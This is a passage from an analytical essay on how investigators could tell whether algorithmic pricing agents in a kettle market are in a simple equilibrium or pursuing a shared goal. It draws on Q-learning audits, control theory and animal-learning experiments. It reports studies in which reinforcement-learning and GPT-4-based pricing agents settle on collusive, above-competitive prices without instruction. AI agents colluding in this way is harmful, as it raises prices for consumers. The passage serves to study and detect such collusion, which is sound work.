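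Once learning is off, last period's two prices determine the next two. We can draw the system as 225 dots, one for each state, with an arrow from each state to the next. Since there are finitely many states, every path ends in a cycle or at a single repeating state. A shock moves the pair to another state, and the old prices return if that state is in the same basin, meaning that its path leads to the same cycle or repeating state as before.

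Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced the transitions from every state. In 914 pairs, or 89.3%, every state led to the same attractor, so these pairs were bound to return after any shock to their prices, whether or not it resembled cheating. The 2020 experiment had a similar result, with 92% of pairs reaching their long-run prices from every possible state. The 2020 paper interpreted this as a sign that the agents could restart cooperation after any disruption. However, the pattern found in both studies fits either account.

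### What agents that have learned nothing do

The audit's null model consisted of 1,024 pairs of agents whose tables contained random numbers. The trained and random pairs each went through 5,120 shock trials.

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials that returned exactly to the old prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average number of steps to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Average number of attractors per pair | 1.13 | 3.39 |
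| Average share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Returns that ended at a collusion index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

The 70.4% is about what chance alone would produce. If every arrow points to a state picked at random, two randomly chosen states lead to the same attractor about two-thirds of the time, so the baseline return rate for a system of this kind is two-thirds rather than zero. Training does make the basin larger, the return faster and the final price higher, but none of these effects requires a threat.

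Price levels also need a baseline. Den Boer and colleagues point out that most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive price, so agents choosing prices at random would charge 1.699 on average. That gives a collusion index of 0.5, compared with 0.668 for the trained pairs.

A return rate ignores the path that prices take as they recover. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) compares whole paths. The researchers force random price cuts on trained agents and on agents that have barely begun to learn, measure how similar the resulting price paths are (allowing for differences in speed), and check whether a clustering program can separate the two groups. The program can separate them when the agents always reprice at the same moment. When agents reprice at independent times and know only the average price their rival has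 charged since their own last update, the trained agents' reactions are hard to tell from those of the barely trained ones. Trained reactions remain recognisable at independent times if each agent can see its rival's current price, as the kettle agents nearly can.

Testing against this null model is better at detecting a learned pattern of price war and recovery. It still can't show that the pattern deters anyone, because the firms in the two-price example would also produce the pattern.

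### Pairing an agent with a stranger

If each agent has learned a strategy for enforcing high prices, it should be able to use that strategy on a new rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by pairing frozen agents from different training runs. Across 2,000 random pairings, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when the two agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

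Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested each agent against a scripted rival that played grim trigger and began by cooperating. Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 undercut this rival within four periods and so lost its cooperation permanently. The agents' tables were large enough to hold a better strategy, since the researchers wrote two working punishment rules by hand in a table of the same size, one that forgives and one that never does.

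The re-matching result suggests that the trained policies have structure away from the settled path, contrary to the audit's description. Structureless policies should produce an index near 0.5, like random pricing, but agents paired with strangers produced 0.134. Away from their usual prices, the agents tend to charge low prices, as they would under a punishment scheme. But the low prices could also be left over from early training, when each agent faces a rival that prices almost at random. The best reply to such a rival is a price of about 1.58, or an index of 0.24, and rows that the agents rarely visited later may preserve something close to that reply. The published results don't settle which explanation is right.

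In the 2020 version of this experiment, the agents kept learning after changing partners. Their extra profit dropped from 85% of the monopoly level to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. So if one kettle shop replaces its agent, the price should return to €40 only if the agents are still learning, and the return may take a long time.

A high price that only a particular pair can sustain does not by itself show that the pair has a collective goal. Two people who share a private code also can't use it with strangers, but the code doesn't give them a goal. A pair that did have a collective goal might also fail the re-matching test, since re-matching breaks up the group. The result does count against each agent having its own strategy for enforcing high prices that it can use with any partner.

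### Whether cheating would have paid

The return after a shock supports the punishment interpretation only if the punishment makes cheating unprofitable. It usually does for a one-period undercut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that such an undercut lost money in 946 pairs, or 92%. The average immediate gain was 0.035, and the average discounted loss afterwards was 0.208.

They then worked out the best possible deviation. If one agent's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary planning problem with 225 states, which a computer can solve exactly. The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already doing as well as they could against their partner, and only one pair consisted of two such agents.

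These findings are compatible because the forced agent cuts its price once and then returns to its learned policy, whereas a better plan exploits the partner's reactions for many periods. By a standard result in dynamic programming, if no one-period change is profitable from any state, then no multi-period plan is profitable either. The forced cut tests a one-period change only from the states that the pair visits when undisturbed, so it can miss a profitable plan that runs through other states.

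The two teams' figures are harder to reconcile on how much agents lose by not playing a best response. The 2020 paper reports that in about half of its pairs both agents were playing a best response along the settled path, and that the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this figure covers only one-step improvements. They are probably right, since the 2020 paper describes solving a system of linear equations, and finding a fully optimal plan is not a linear problem. Differences in training explain at most part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4%, although that is a small sample.

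If the audit is right, nearly all these pairs are at a stable equilibrium in the sense that their own dynamics maintain the high price and restore it after a shock. But at least one of the two agents could still gain by changing its policy alone. This adds a third possible explanation for the kettle price staying at €40. Undercutting might be unprofitable, the group might be pursuing that price, or undercutting might be profitable but no agent ever tries it in the right way.

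### The case for calling it collusion

In a 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues defend the punishment reading with evidence that doesn't depend on prices returning. They distinguish genuine collusion, in which agents avoid price cuts because rivals would retaliate, from spurious collusion, in which agents miss a chance to earn more. The threat of retaliation can deter price cuts only if agents remember past prices and care about future profits. So the researchers train new agents without memory or without concern for future profits, and examine the prices they reach.

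The market in these simulations has a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Agents without memory almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Agents with memory that gave little weight to future profits also priced competitively, while patient agents with memory earned more than 80% of monopoly profits. These agents explored by choosing prices at random. Other agents explored because their tables started with unrealistically high entries, which made every untried price look attractive, and they reached high prices even when they gave almost no weight to future profits. Neither these impatient agents nor the agents without memory punished forced price cuts.

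This is better evidence of deterrence than any return after a shock, because it changes the conditions that deterrence needs. It shows that memory and patience affect what the agents learn, but not that what they learn deters every profitable deviation. The audit's 17.5% figure suggests that some profitable deviations are not deterred, though even according to the audit, retaliation may discourage a simple one-period cut.

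Other kinds of agent may learn better punishments. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used neural networks that choose from a continuous range of prices, and some pairs reached a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable. In the others, the gain from deviating was typically a few hundredths of a percent. The audit's Q-learning pairs passed a similar one-period test 92% of the time, so it would be useful to know whether longer deviations are also profitable against Frick's agents.

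### Changing an agent's memory

The state of a language model that sets prices is mostly text, which an investigator can read and edit, rather than a table that can be enumerated. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes how Fish and colleagues used this kind of state in a duopoly modelled on the 2020 experiment. Each agent, based on GPT-4, received the market history of the last 100 periods and the "plans and insights" it had written for itself in the previous period. Runs lasted 300 periods. Prices ended up above the competitive level although the instructions never mentioned collusion. They were higher when the prompt warned against undermining profitability than when it pointed out that undercutting can increase sales.

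Fish and colleagues then reset finished simulations to an earlier period, replaced an agent's plans with text that expressed concern about starting a price war, and reran the market from there. The resulting prices were significantly higher than the original ones. This is a state shock to memory, because the prompt and the market stayed the same and the agent would write new plans in the next period. It shows that the written plans affect prices, which a forced price cut could not have shown. The content of the plans seems to have mattered, not just the disruption of replacing them, because plans that favoured undercutting lowered prices.

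As Garra describes it, the comparison concerns the price that follows the replacement, so it measures the effect of the shock, not recovery from it. To look for a restoring response, an investigator would let the market keep running and check whether the agent returned to its old plans. They would also need to edit the price history in some runs, because the agent could reconstruct a high-price strategy from 100 periods of high prices.

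Fish and colleagues also estimated how each agent's price depended on the previous period's prices. The more an agent's rival had charged, the more the agent charged, and agents changed their own prices gradually. This pattern is consistent with reward and punishment, but it is weak evidence of retaliation on its own. When products differ, as they do in this market, even a firm that ignores the future does best to raise its price when its rival does.

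The settled state may depend on the model. When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the first prompt again led to higher prices than the second, but only about 5% of runs with the first prompt ended above the monopoly price. With the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. An investigator should therefore run the shock test with the same model and prompt that the firms use.

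### What a return can measure

If the system returns to the same outcome after small shocks, that outcome is stable, and the return time shows how strongly the system corrects itself. Investigators can use larger and more varied shocks to estimate the basin's size. If 20 shocks put the system into randomly chosen states and it returns every time, the investigator can be 95% confident that the basin covers at least 86% of the states from which those 20 were drawn.

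Even that wouldn't show that the agents had learned anything. Some random pairs have one very large basin, so about one random pair in five would return after all 20 shocks. Speed helps distinguish trained pairs from random ones, since the trained pairs returned almost three times as fast. In a real market, though, a regulator may be able to apply only two or three shocks, and may not have untrained copies of the shops' agents for comparison.

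A state shock leaves both the rules and any group goal in place, so either could bring the kettle's price back to €40. More shocks would therefore not distinguish an equilibrium from collective goal pursuit. A failure to return is also ambiguous, because the shock may have moved independent agents into another basin of attraction or left a group without the means to reach its goal.

The investigator therefore has to change the rules, but must first turn learning back on, which undoes one of the controls. A new tax doesn't alter any entry in a frozen table, so two frozen agents would keep their old prices however large the tax, and the test would reveal nothing about what they pursue.

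## Change the rules so that the two hypotheses come apart

A new rule can reveal a system's goal only if the system can respond to the rule. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. By this definition, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

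By this definition, the two independent firms in the duopoly are agents too, since each cuts its output from 30 units to 26 when a tax of 12 makes selling less profitable. So evidence that a market adapts isn't enough to settle whether it has a collective goal. The investigator also has to find out what goal the adaptation serves.

### A mouse on ice

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

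$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30.

Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips to the opposite side 75% of the time. Choosing left now usually lands the mouse on the right, so left becomes the better choice, by 0.70 to 0.30. This is a small example of re-routing, since the mouse gets to the same cheese by making the opposite choice. Moving the cheese instead, so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, also makes left the better choice.

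If the experimenter makes both changes at once, right is best again, so the mouse behaves as before and an observer might mistake it for a rock. A milder change can also leave the behaviour unchanged. If the ice becomes a little more slippery and the mouse reaches its chosen side with probability 0.6, choosing right still gives it a 0.58 chance of cheese.

Kenton and colleagues distinguish two ways of intervening. An object-level intervention sets a variable's value in one particular round, for example by picking up a mouse and putting it on the left. The mouse has already settled on a policy and has no chance to adapt. A mechanism intervention changes the probabilities that determine the variable's value in every round, so a mouse that learns from earlier rounds can adjust. The first is a state shock and the second is a rule change, but a rule change can reveal how a system would adapt only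 if the system has some way of learning about the change.

### Goals and means

The mouse adjusts to changes in both the ice and the cheese, but it wants only the cheese. Kenton and colleagues use two checks to distinguish what an agent values for its own sake from what it uses as a means.

One check is to cut the links between a variable and everything it affects. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, its position was only a means to getting the cheese. The cheese affects nothing else in this model, so there are no links to cut, and the mouse still adjusts when the cheese moves.

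The other check cuts the links between the agent's actions and their effects. If the mouse's choices no longer influence where it ends up, it has no reason to respond to the cheese's location. If its choices still change when the cheese moves, something other than the pursuit of cheese is changing them. In both checks, the cut must last and the agent must be able to learn about it.

The kettle regulator could in principle run the same two checks. To find out whether the agents value the €40 price or only the profit it brings, the regulator would pay each shop a fixed weekly sum, take away whatever it earned from sales, and then impose the weekly limit on price changes. Agents that pursued only profit would have no reason to look for a new way back to €40. For the second check, the regulator would show buyers a price of €30 whatever the agents posted. If the agents still responded to new rules,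 they might just be reacting to the wording of the notice.

The result depends on which variables the investigator includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. When the model includes all three, the designer's inferred goal is a correct reading, but when it omits whether the reading is correct, the inferred goal is the thermometer itself. A regulator who recorded prices but not profits could therefore conclude that the agents valued the price for its own sake. This mistake is easy to make because profits, unlike prices, usually aren't public.

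### What the method assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their procedure labels decisions and goals correctly. The most demanding assumption is that every agent can learn of each change and responds to it optimally. In the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, very few of the Q-learning agents were doing as well as they could against their partners, so they were far from meeting this assumption.

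The proof also assumes that agents never switch between equally good policies for no reason. This matters under the fixed weekly payment, because a profit-seeking agent then earns the same whatever price it charges. It might keep charging €40 or drift to €33, and neither would be much evidence about its goal. The investigator must also be able to impose any relationship between a variable and its causes, which is realistic in a simulation but not in a market.

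The procedure misses some agents. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, the first agent's choice affects the second agent's payoff but doesn't directly affect its own, which depends on what the second agent chooses. The first agent could still gain by adopting a policy that leads the second to change its behaviour, but the assumptions exclude such policies, so the algorithm wrongly treats the first agent as part of the background. Retaliation between shops can work in a similar way, because a shop may match price cuts to change how its rivals set prices. An investigator can therefore use the definition and the two checks to help design an experiment, but shouldn't expect to reach a verdict on a real market by running the algorithm.

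An animal with an obvious goal can also fail to respond optimally. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) put 40 hungry chicks one at a time in a runway where the food cup moved in the same direction as the chick. For half of them, the cup moved half as far as they did, and they reached it in 94% to 99% of trials. For the others, it moved twice as far, so they could reach it only by walking away from it. These chicks mostly chased the cup, which drove it farther away. Even with 100 trials each over ten days, they succeeded in only 22% of trials when all their visible surroundings moved with the cup and 35% when the cup moved alone. Once the cup stood still, every group succeeded at least 96% of the time.

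Hershberger concluded that chicks ordinarily approach food through an automatic feedback loop, which worked against them in the reversed runway. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* describes the same result as a conditioned tendency to approach food, which the chicks had to overcome. On either interpretation, a system's failure to change its route is weak evidence that it has no goal.

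### Where the system ends

Suppose an engineer alters a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent.

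They treat reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, the same way. They count the training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but they generally don't count the finished policy because it no longer changes. The investigator therefore has to decide what belongs to the system before imposing a rule.

| What counts as the system | How it can respond to the weekly limit | What a return to €40 would suggest |
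| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents with frozen pricing tables | Only with responses already in the tables | The old policy happens to work under the new rule |
| Agents that are still learning | By trial and error, over many price changes | The agents have learned another way to reach €40 |
| Language models that read the rule in their prompts | From their next decision, with no retraining | The models have used what they read |
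| Agents together with their vendors | Vendors retrain the agents or rewrite their prompts | The vendors may have found the new means |

Language models are neither clearly frozen nor clearly learning systems. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) turns Kenton and colleagues' definition into a scale. A thermostat can't adapt, while a language model adapts to its context without any change to its parameters. An investigator can therefore freeze a model's weights and still see its pricing policy change as soon as the prompt mentions the new rule.

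Agents that learn only from experience pose the reverse problem. Announcing the rule in a document they never read has no effect on them. They have to set prices under the rule for long enough to discover that a price cut is now profitable.

If all five kettle shops buy software from one company, and its engineers release an update during the test, the update could cause the price to return to €40. The investigator should lock the software versions, or at least record every update.

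### Levers and pellets

Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats. A rat might press a lever to get food, or simply out of habit when it sees the lever. *Hierarchical Action Control* sets out a practical definition that came from work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. An action is goal-directed if it is sensitive both to changes in what it causes and to changes in how much the result is worth.

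*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes an experiment for each half of this definition. In contingency degradation, a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets, and the experimenter then delivers pellets whether or not it presses. A rat that was pressing for the pellets will press less. In outcome devaluation, a rat learns to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter lets it have as much of one food as it wants, then offers it the lever and chain again, usually without rewards, so that it can't relearn the value of each action during the test. A goal-directed rat favours the action that used to bring the food it still wants.

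In the kettle market, the regulator could devalue the high price by taxing away all profit above what a price of €30 would bring. Agents that kept charging €40 would be either following a habit or pursuing the price itself. Blocking their current means of keeping the price there would distinguish the two, because agents following a habit wouldn't look for new means. The same test would help with the earlier problem of telling a defended price from inertia after a small tax.

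Testing whether agents respond to a change in an outcome's value can give a different result from testing whether they respond when the outcome stops depending on their actions. In *Chronic corticosterone administration induces negative valence and impairs positive valence behaviors*, mice with extended training pressed about as often for a devalued food as for a valued one, which looks like a habit. But the same mice pressed a lever much less once food no longer depended on pressing it. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* cites the opposite pattern in rats, where damage to hippocampal structures removed sensitivity to contingency but not to value. A lack of response in only one of the two tests is therefore not enough to conclude that the agents are acting from habit.

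### Powers's test for the controlled variable

William Powers held that purposeful behaviour keeps some perceived variable near a preferred value, and he devised a test to identify that variable (Powers, 1995, *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial*). The experimenter disturbs a candidate variable and predicts how far it would move if nothing opposed the disturbance. If it moves no more than about a tenth as far, the experimenter traces the opposition to the system's own actions and then prevents the system from sensing the variable. If the opposition continues, the experimenter has picked the wrong variable.

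Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, tried this on people. Each subject saw four cursors moved up and down by random disturbances and had one handle that also moved all four, two in one direction and two in the other. The subject chose one cursor to hold still. Powers identified it by comparing each cursor's actual variation with the variation expected if the handle movements were unrelated to the disturbances. On his scale, 0 means no control and a negative score means the subject is stabilising the cursor. The chosen cursor typically scored between −4 and −9, and the others came close to 0 in ten-minute runs. Covering the chosen cursor with cardboard ended the control, but covering the others made no difference.

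Just watching the behaviour works much less well. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed people a video of two pens pulling on a knotted pair of rubber bands. One person was trying to keep the knot over a dot, and viewers had to guess that person's instructions. None of the 102 viewers in the first study guessed correctly. Some thought the person was drawing, for example, two kangaroos boxing. Telling viewers to watch the knot hardly helped in a later study, where only 5 out of 40 guessed correctly. A regulator who tries to infer the agents' goals from price charts may do no better.

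The rubber-band study also suggests that the investigator should test candidate variables that the agents can observe. Willett and colleagues' computer model fitted the person's movements best when its target was slightly away from the dot, apparently because the person saw the board at an angle and was controlling what they saw. Similarly, the kettle agents may be holding the listed price steady rather than what buyers pay after delivery charges.

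However, firms can pass Powers's test without a shared aim, so the test can show that the market stabilises its price but not that the firms do so together. In the duopoly, holding one firm's output 6 units above normal lowers the price by only 3, because the other firm cuts back. With $n$ independent firms in the same market, the others' reactions reduce the effect to $1/n$ of what it would otherwise be. Ten such firms would therefore meet the one-tenth standard. They would also stop opposing the disturbance if they could no longer observe prices or output.

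A fixed feedback loop can also compensate for some rule changes. In Powers's model of lever pressing, a rat that wants two pellets a minute and gets one for every ten presses will press 20 times a minute. If each pellet takes 20 presses, the rat will press 40 times a minute. Likewise, a thermostat with a weaker heater will keep the heater on for longer. Neither has to change its policy. In another of Powers's experiments, the handle worked backwards near the centre of the screen. People skipped across that region to the next position where they could hold the cursor, and a simple computer simulation did the same. The rule change therefore has to remove the old means or reverse its effect everywhere, because a system may compensate for a weaker change without finding a new means.

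### A protocol for the rule change

These designs can be combined in the kettle market. Before changing the rule, the investigator names the suspected goal, such as an average listed price of €40, and writes down how the market should behave under the new rule, because otherwise almost any response can count as success.

The rule then has to block the current means, which is matching a price cut within minutes. The weekly limit probably does this, but with a limit of one change an hour, retaliation might still be fast enough to work. If so, the price would stay at €40 because the old means still worked, and the investigator could mistake this for pursuit of a goal.

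The rule change has to leave at least one other way to reach €40, or a group with a goal will look like an equilibrium that has moved. The investigator also needs to know how much this alternative costs the shop that takes it and how much the other shops gain. Suppose that when one shop stops advertising in its rivals' best regions, each of the other four gains €200 a week. What each hypothesis predicts then depends on how much the change costs the shop that makes it.

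| Weekly effect on the shop that stops advertising | Independent shops | Group maximising joint profit | Group defending €40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gains €100 | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Loses €500 | Continue | Stop | Stop |
| Loses €900 | Continue | Continue | Stop |

If stopping is profitable for the shop itself, every hypothesis predicts the same thing, so the experiment can't distinguish them. At a loss of €500, the group gains €300 when a shop stops, but that shop is worse off. This case separates the hypotheses only if the shops can't tell who has stopped. If they can, five selfish shops might all stop for fear that the others would start again, since each is €300 better off when all of them stop.

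Next, the investigator confirms that the rule binds. The investigator can use the price logs to check whether the agents are obeying the weekly limit, but the agents may still be retaliating through coupons or delivery charges. It also helps to pay one shop to cut its price for a week under the new rule and check whether the cut would have been profitable without the payment, because slower retaliation can still deter a price cut, as in the repeated duopoly. Without this check, the investigator could use a rule that changes nobody's incentives and mistake an ordinary equilibrium for a group pursuing a shared goal.

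The investigator should also vary what the members are told. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* describes a human version of the devaluation experiment that shows why. Participants learned which way to tilt a vending machine to get each of two snacks. The experimenters then told them that one snack was worth fewer credits and let them choose without feedback. Anyone who switched to the other snack must have combined the new information with what they already knew, because they had no chance to learn by trial and error.

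The investigator can run copies of the kettle agents in three kinds of simulated market: one where the rule changes and the agents are told, one where it changes and they aren't told, and one where they are told of a change that never happens. If prices move as much after a false announcement as after a true one, the agents are responding to the announcement. If prices move only where the rule has really changed, and only after a delay, the agents are learning from results. When the agents aren't told of a change, a lack of response may just mean that they didn't notice it. The timing of the announcement also matters, because early notice lets the agents act before the change takes effect.

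Some kettle markets should get a sham change, in which the agents go through the same restart and receive a notice of the same length, but the new rule limits how often shops can change their product photographs. Without the sham, the investigator could mistake the effect of an interruption or a stern notice for the effect of the rule. The sham is especially important for language models, because Fish and colleagues found that the wording of a prompt can raise or lower prices. Animal researchers use a similar control. In *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action control*, one group of mice spent seven more days earning pellets by pressing a lever, while another got them at random on the same kind of schedule. Both groups had the same sessions and differed only in whether pressing caused food. In the analysis, each market counts as one observation, however many agents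 it contains.

The investigator also has to fix the waiting time in advance. Otherwise they can stop when the price happens to be near €40, or keep going until it is. If the wait is too short, slow learners will seem to have settled at a new price while they are still returning to the old one. Kenton and colleagues would measure the response after learning has converged, which strictly speaking takes infinitely many rounds.

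Even an approximation can take far too long in a real market. If the kettle agents needed 500,000 price changes to settle, as Q-learning agents well might, they would take almost five years at one change every five minutes, and about 9,600 years under the weekly limit. The investigator would have to retrain copies of such agents in a simulation under the new rule and wait for the copies to settle.

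## Separate late correction from action in advance

Even if the retrained copies settle at €40 with the weekly limit in place, the investigator can't conclude from this alone that any part of the system foresaw the rule's effect. A simple feedback loop, like the thermostat with the weaker heater, can restore an outcome after a rule change by correcting errors as they appear. Timing helps to distinguish foresight from feedback, because such a loop can't start correcting until the outcome has moved.

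### Two feedback rules

Take a quantity $x$ that decays at rate $a$ when left alone. A controller adds a push $u$, and the outside world adds a push $d$:

$$x' = -ax + u + d$$

The controller's target for $x$ is $g$, and the rule change is a lasting shift in $d$. Under proportional control, the push is a multiple of the current gap, $u = k(g - x)$. Setting $x'$ to zero shows where the system settles:

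$$\bar{x} = \frac{kg + d}{a + k}$$

With $a = 1$, $k = 4$ and $g = 10$, $x$ is 8 when $d$ is 0 and 9 when $d$ is 5. Without a controller, the same change in $d$ would have moved $x$ by 5. Proportional control therefore removes most of the effect, but $x$ still moves by 1.

Under integral control, the push changes at a rate proportional to the gap, $u' = k(g - x)$. It keeps changing until the gap is zero, so the system can settle only at $g$. If $d$ rises from 0 to 5, the push eventually falls from 10 to 5 and $x$ returns to 10. In the long run, $x$ returns to 10 for any constant $d$, and the controller never needs to measure $d$. Combined proportional and integral control is common in industry, and Stanford University's *Integral action* lists the zero long-run effect of a constant disturbance as one of its advantages.

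The correction is late, however. When $d$ jumps to 5, $x$ climbs to about 11.8, falls to about 9.2 and takes roughly six units of time to settle within 0.1 of its target. The controller can't prevent the first rise, because $u$ doesn't change until $x$ has left 10. An investigator who recorded only the settled values would see $x$ at its target and miss the delay.

Five kettle agents could work this way without sharing any aim. Suppose each shop has told its agent to sell 100 kettles a week, and each agent raises its price a little when sales are above 100 and lowers it a little when they are below. At €40, buyers want 500 kettles a week. If the government adds a €5 fee at the checkout, buyers at first pay €45 and sales fall. All five agents then lower their listed prices until each sells 100 again, which happens at €35, when buyers again pay €40 in total. This meets the definition of re-routing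 because buyers pay the same total as before, but through a different listed price.

### Where integral control fails

This controller cannot fully cancel a disturbance that keeps growing. If $d$ rises by $r$ per unit of time, the push has to fall at the same rate to cancel it, but the integral rule lowers the push only while $x$ is above $g$. So $x$ settles at $g + r/k$ for as long as $d$ keeps growing at that rate. With $r = 1$ and the earlier numbers, that is 10.25. Adding a second integrator, which accumulates the running total itself, can remove this error, but an accelerating disturbance would still leave an error.

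Reversing the effect of $u$ does more damage. The equation becomes $x' = -ax - u + d$. When $x$ falls below its target, the rule raises $u$, which now pushes $x$ down further. With $a = 1$ and $k = 4$, the gap eventually grows almost fivefold per unit of time. The target is still an equilibrium, but an unstable one, like the marble balanced on the upturned bowl.

Both failures suggest rule changes an investigator could use. If the checkout fee rose by €1 a week, the five sales-target agents would leave buyers paying slightly more than €40 for as long as it kept rising. Agents that had read the schedule could lower their listed prices by €1 at each increase and keep the total at €40. Reversing the effect of the agents' actions is harder to arrange outside a simulation. A system that recovers from a reversal must have changed its policy, but failing to recover proves little, since Hershberger's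 chicks mostly kept chasing the retreating food cup.

### Cells that adapt perfectly

Living cells use integral control too. When *E. coli* bacteria suddenly meet more of a nutrient, they change how often they tumble, then return to their earlier rate within seconds, although the extra nutrient is still there. This is another case of perfect adaptation, which Xiao and Doyle point out is the same property engineers call constant disturbance rejection. The adaptation is robust if it survives changes in the system's own parameters.

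Experiments had shown that the bacterium's adaptation stays precise despite large changes in the amounts of the proteins involved. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed that a leading model of the network has integral control in its structure. They also argued that robust perfect adaptation requires integral control in some form. In *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, Sontag rewrites a version of the model to make the integrator visible. The total concentration of receptors changes at a rate proportional to the gap between the receptors' current activity and its resting level, so the total is a running sum of past gaps.

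Yeast cells also show the constant error. *Rate thresholds in cell signaling have functional and phenotypic consequences* (Thiemicke and Neuert, 2023) reviews experiments on Hog1, a protein that moves into the nucleus when the surroundings become saltier. After a sudden increase in salt, the Hog1 signal rises and then returns exactly to its starting level. Under a steady increase, it settles at a constant higher level, as expected from the formula $r/k$, and under an accelerating increase, it eventually grows linearly. Simple integral control doesn't explain why the signal doesn't respond at all below a certain rate of increase. The enzyme Ptp2 sets that threshold.

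### Does exact correction require a model?

The internal model principle in control theory is close to the claim that a system must somehow represent a disturbance to cancel it exactly. The principle goes back to *The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976). In Sontag's version, a system that adapts to every signal in some class must contain a part that can generate all the signals in that class. For constant signals, an integrator is enough, because it holds its value when its input is zero. For a sine wave of known frequency, the system needs an oscillator of that frequency.

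The principle needs extra conditions, because a system whose output is always zero adapts to every input without modelling any of them. Sontag excludes such cases by requiring the output to react to sudden changes in the input. Wonham and Francis instead require regulation to keep working when the controlled system changes.

The word "model" also suggests more than the theorem proves. Wonham (2018), a later note with the same title as the 1976 paper, says the principle captures only a "primitive" intelligence and leaves learning and problem-solving open. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) compares these models with the ones in Bayesian theories of the mind, where a system revises its estimate of a hidden state as observations come in. It proves that an internal model of this kind does count as Bayesian filtering, but a simplistic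 case in which the observations never really change the estimate, much as a clock set to the right time runs without being checked against the sky.

An integrator may be enough to produce an exact return to €40 after a constant fee. The sine wave is a bigger problem for the test because a controller containing the right oscillator can move in step with a regular disturbance and counteract each rise as it begins, without an error to trigger the response. Similarly, if the regulator had changed the kettle rules every January for years, pricing software tuned on those years might start adjusting in December whether or not anyone announced a new rule.

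### What counts as anticipation

Statisticians who evaluate policies have had to define anticipation carefully because it undermines difference-in-differences, one of their main methods. This method compares the change in an outcome where a policy was introduced with the change over the same period where it wasn't. Researchers usually also assume "no anticipation". In *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025) point out that the standard formula for this assumption rules out only an effect of later treatments on earlier outcomes, which is impossible anyway. Researchers are really worried that people will act on the plan before the policy starts. One study, for example, found signs that insurers in Pennsylvania had changed their premiums before the federal government approved the state's expansion of Medicaid,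 the public health insurance programme.

Piccininni and colleagues therefore give the plan its own variable, $P$, separate from the policy. Let $Y_1(1)$ be the outcome just before the policy starts if there is a plan, and $Y_1(0)$ the outcome at the same time if there isn't one. The anticipation effect is

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_1(1) - Y_1(0) \mid P = 1\,\right]$$

It is the plan's average effect on the early outcome in the places that had a plan. Suppose kettles sell for €40 in several markets that learn of a coming rule. The price rises to €42 before the rule starts, then falls to €36 afterward. Markets without the rule stay at €40. Comparing the last week before the rule with a week after it gives an effect of −€6. If the plan affects later prices only through the rule, the true effect is −€4, and the other −€2 comes from subtracting the anticipation effect of +€2.

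In *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior*, Gong (2021) notes that researchers who suspect anticipation often drop the data from just before the policy takes effect. In this test, the investigator needs those data more than any others.

As a working definition, a system anticipates a rule if the announcement changes what its members do before the rule has had any effect on the outcome. Members' actions have to include more than the price, because a group that prepared well for the weekly limit might keep the kettle at exactly €40 throughout, and the only early sign would be in its advertising or delivery charges.

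A response between the start of the rule and its first effect may still be a reaction to the rule. If the weekly limit starts on Monday and the average price first moves on Thursday, an agent that changes its advertising on Tuesday meets the definition. But it may have done so only because the marketplace had just rejected its second price change of the week. Responses before Monday are better evidence of anticipation. An early response is an anticipatory counter-move only if it helps to preserve the old outcome. Agents that sharply cut their prices after seeing the notice would be anticipating the rule without re-routing.

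### Announcements, withdrawals and unfamiliar rules

The rule-change protocol already requires copies of the market that differ in what the agents are told, and these copies can also show when each response begins.

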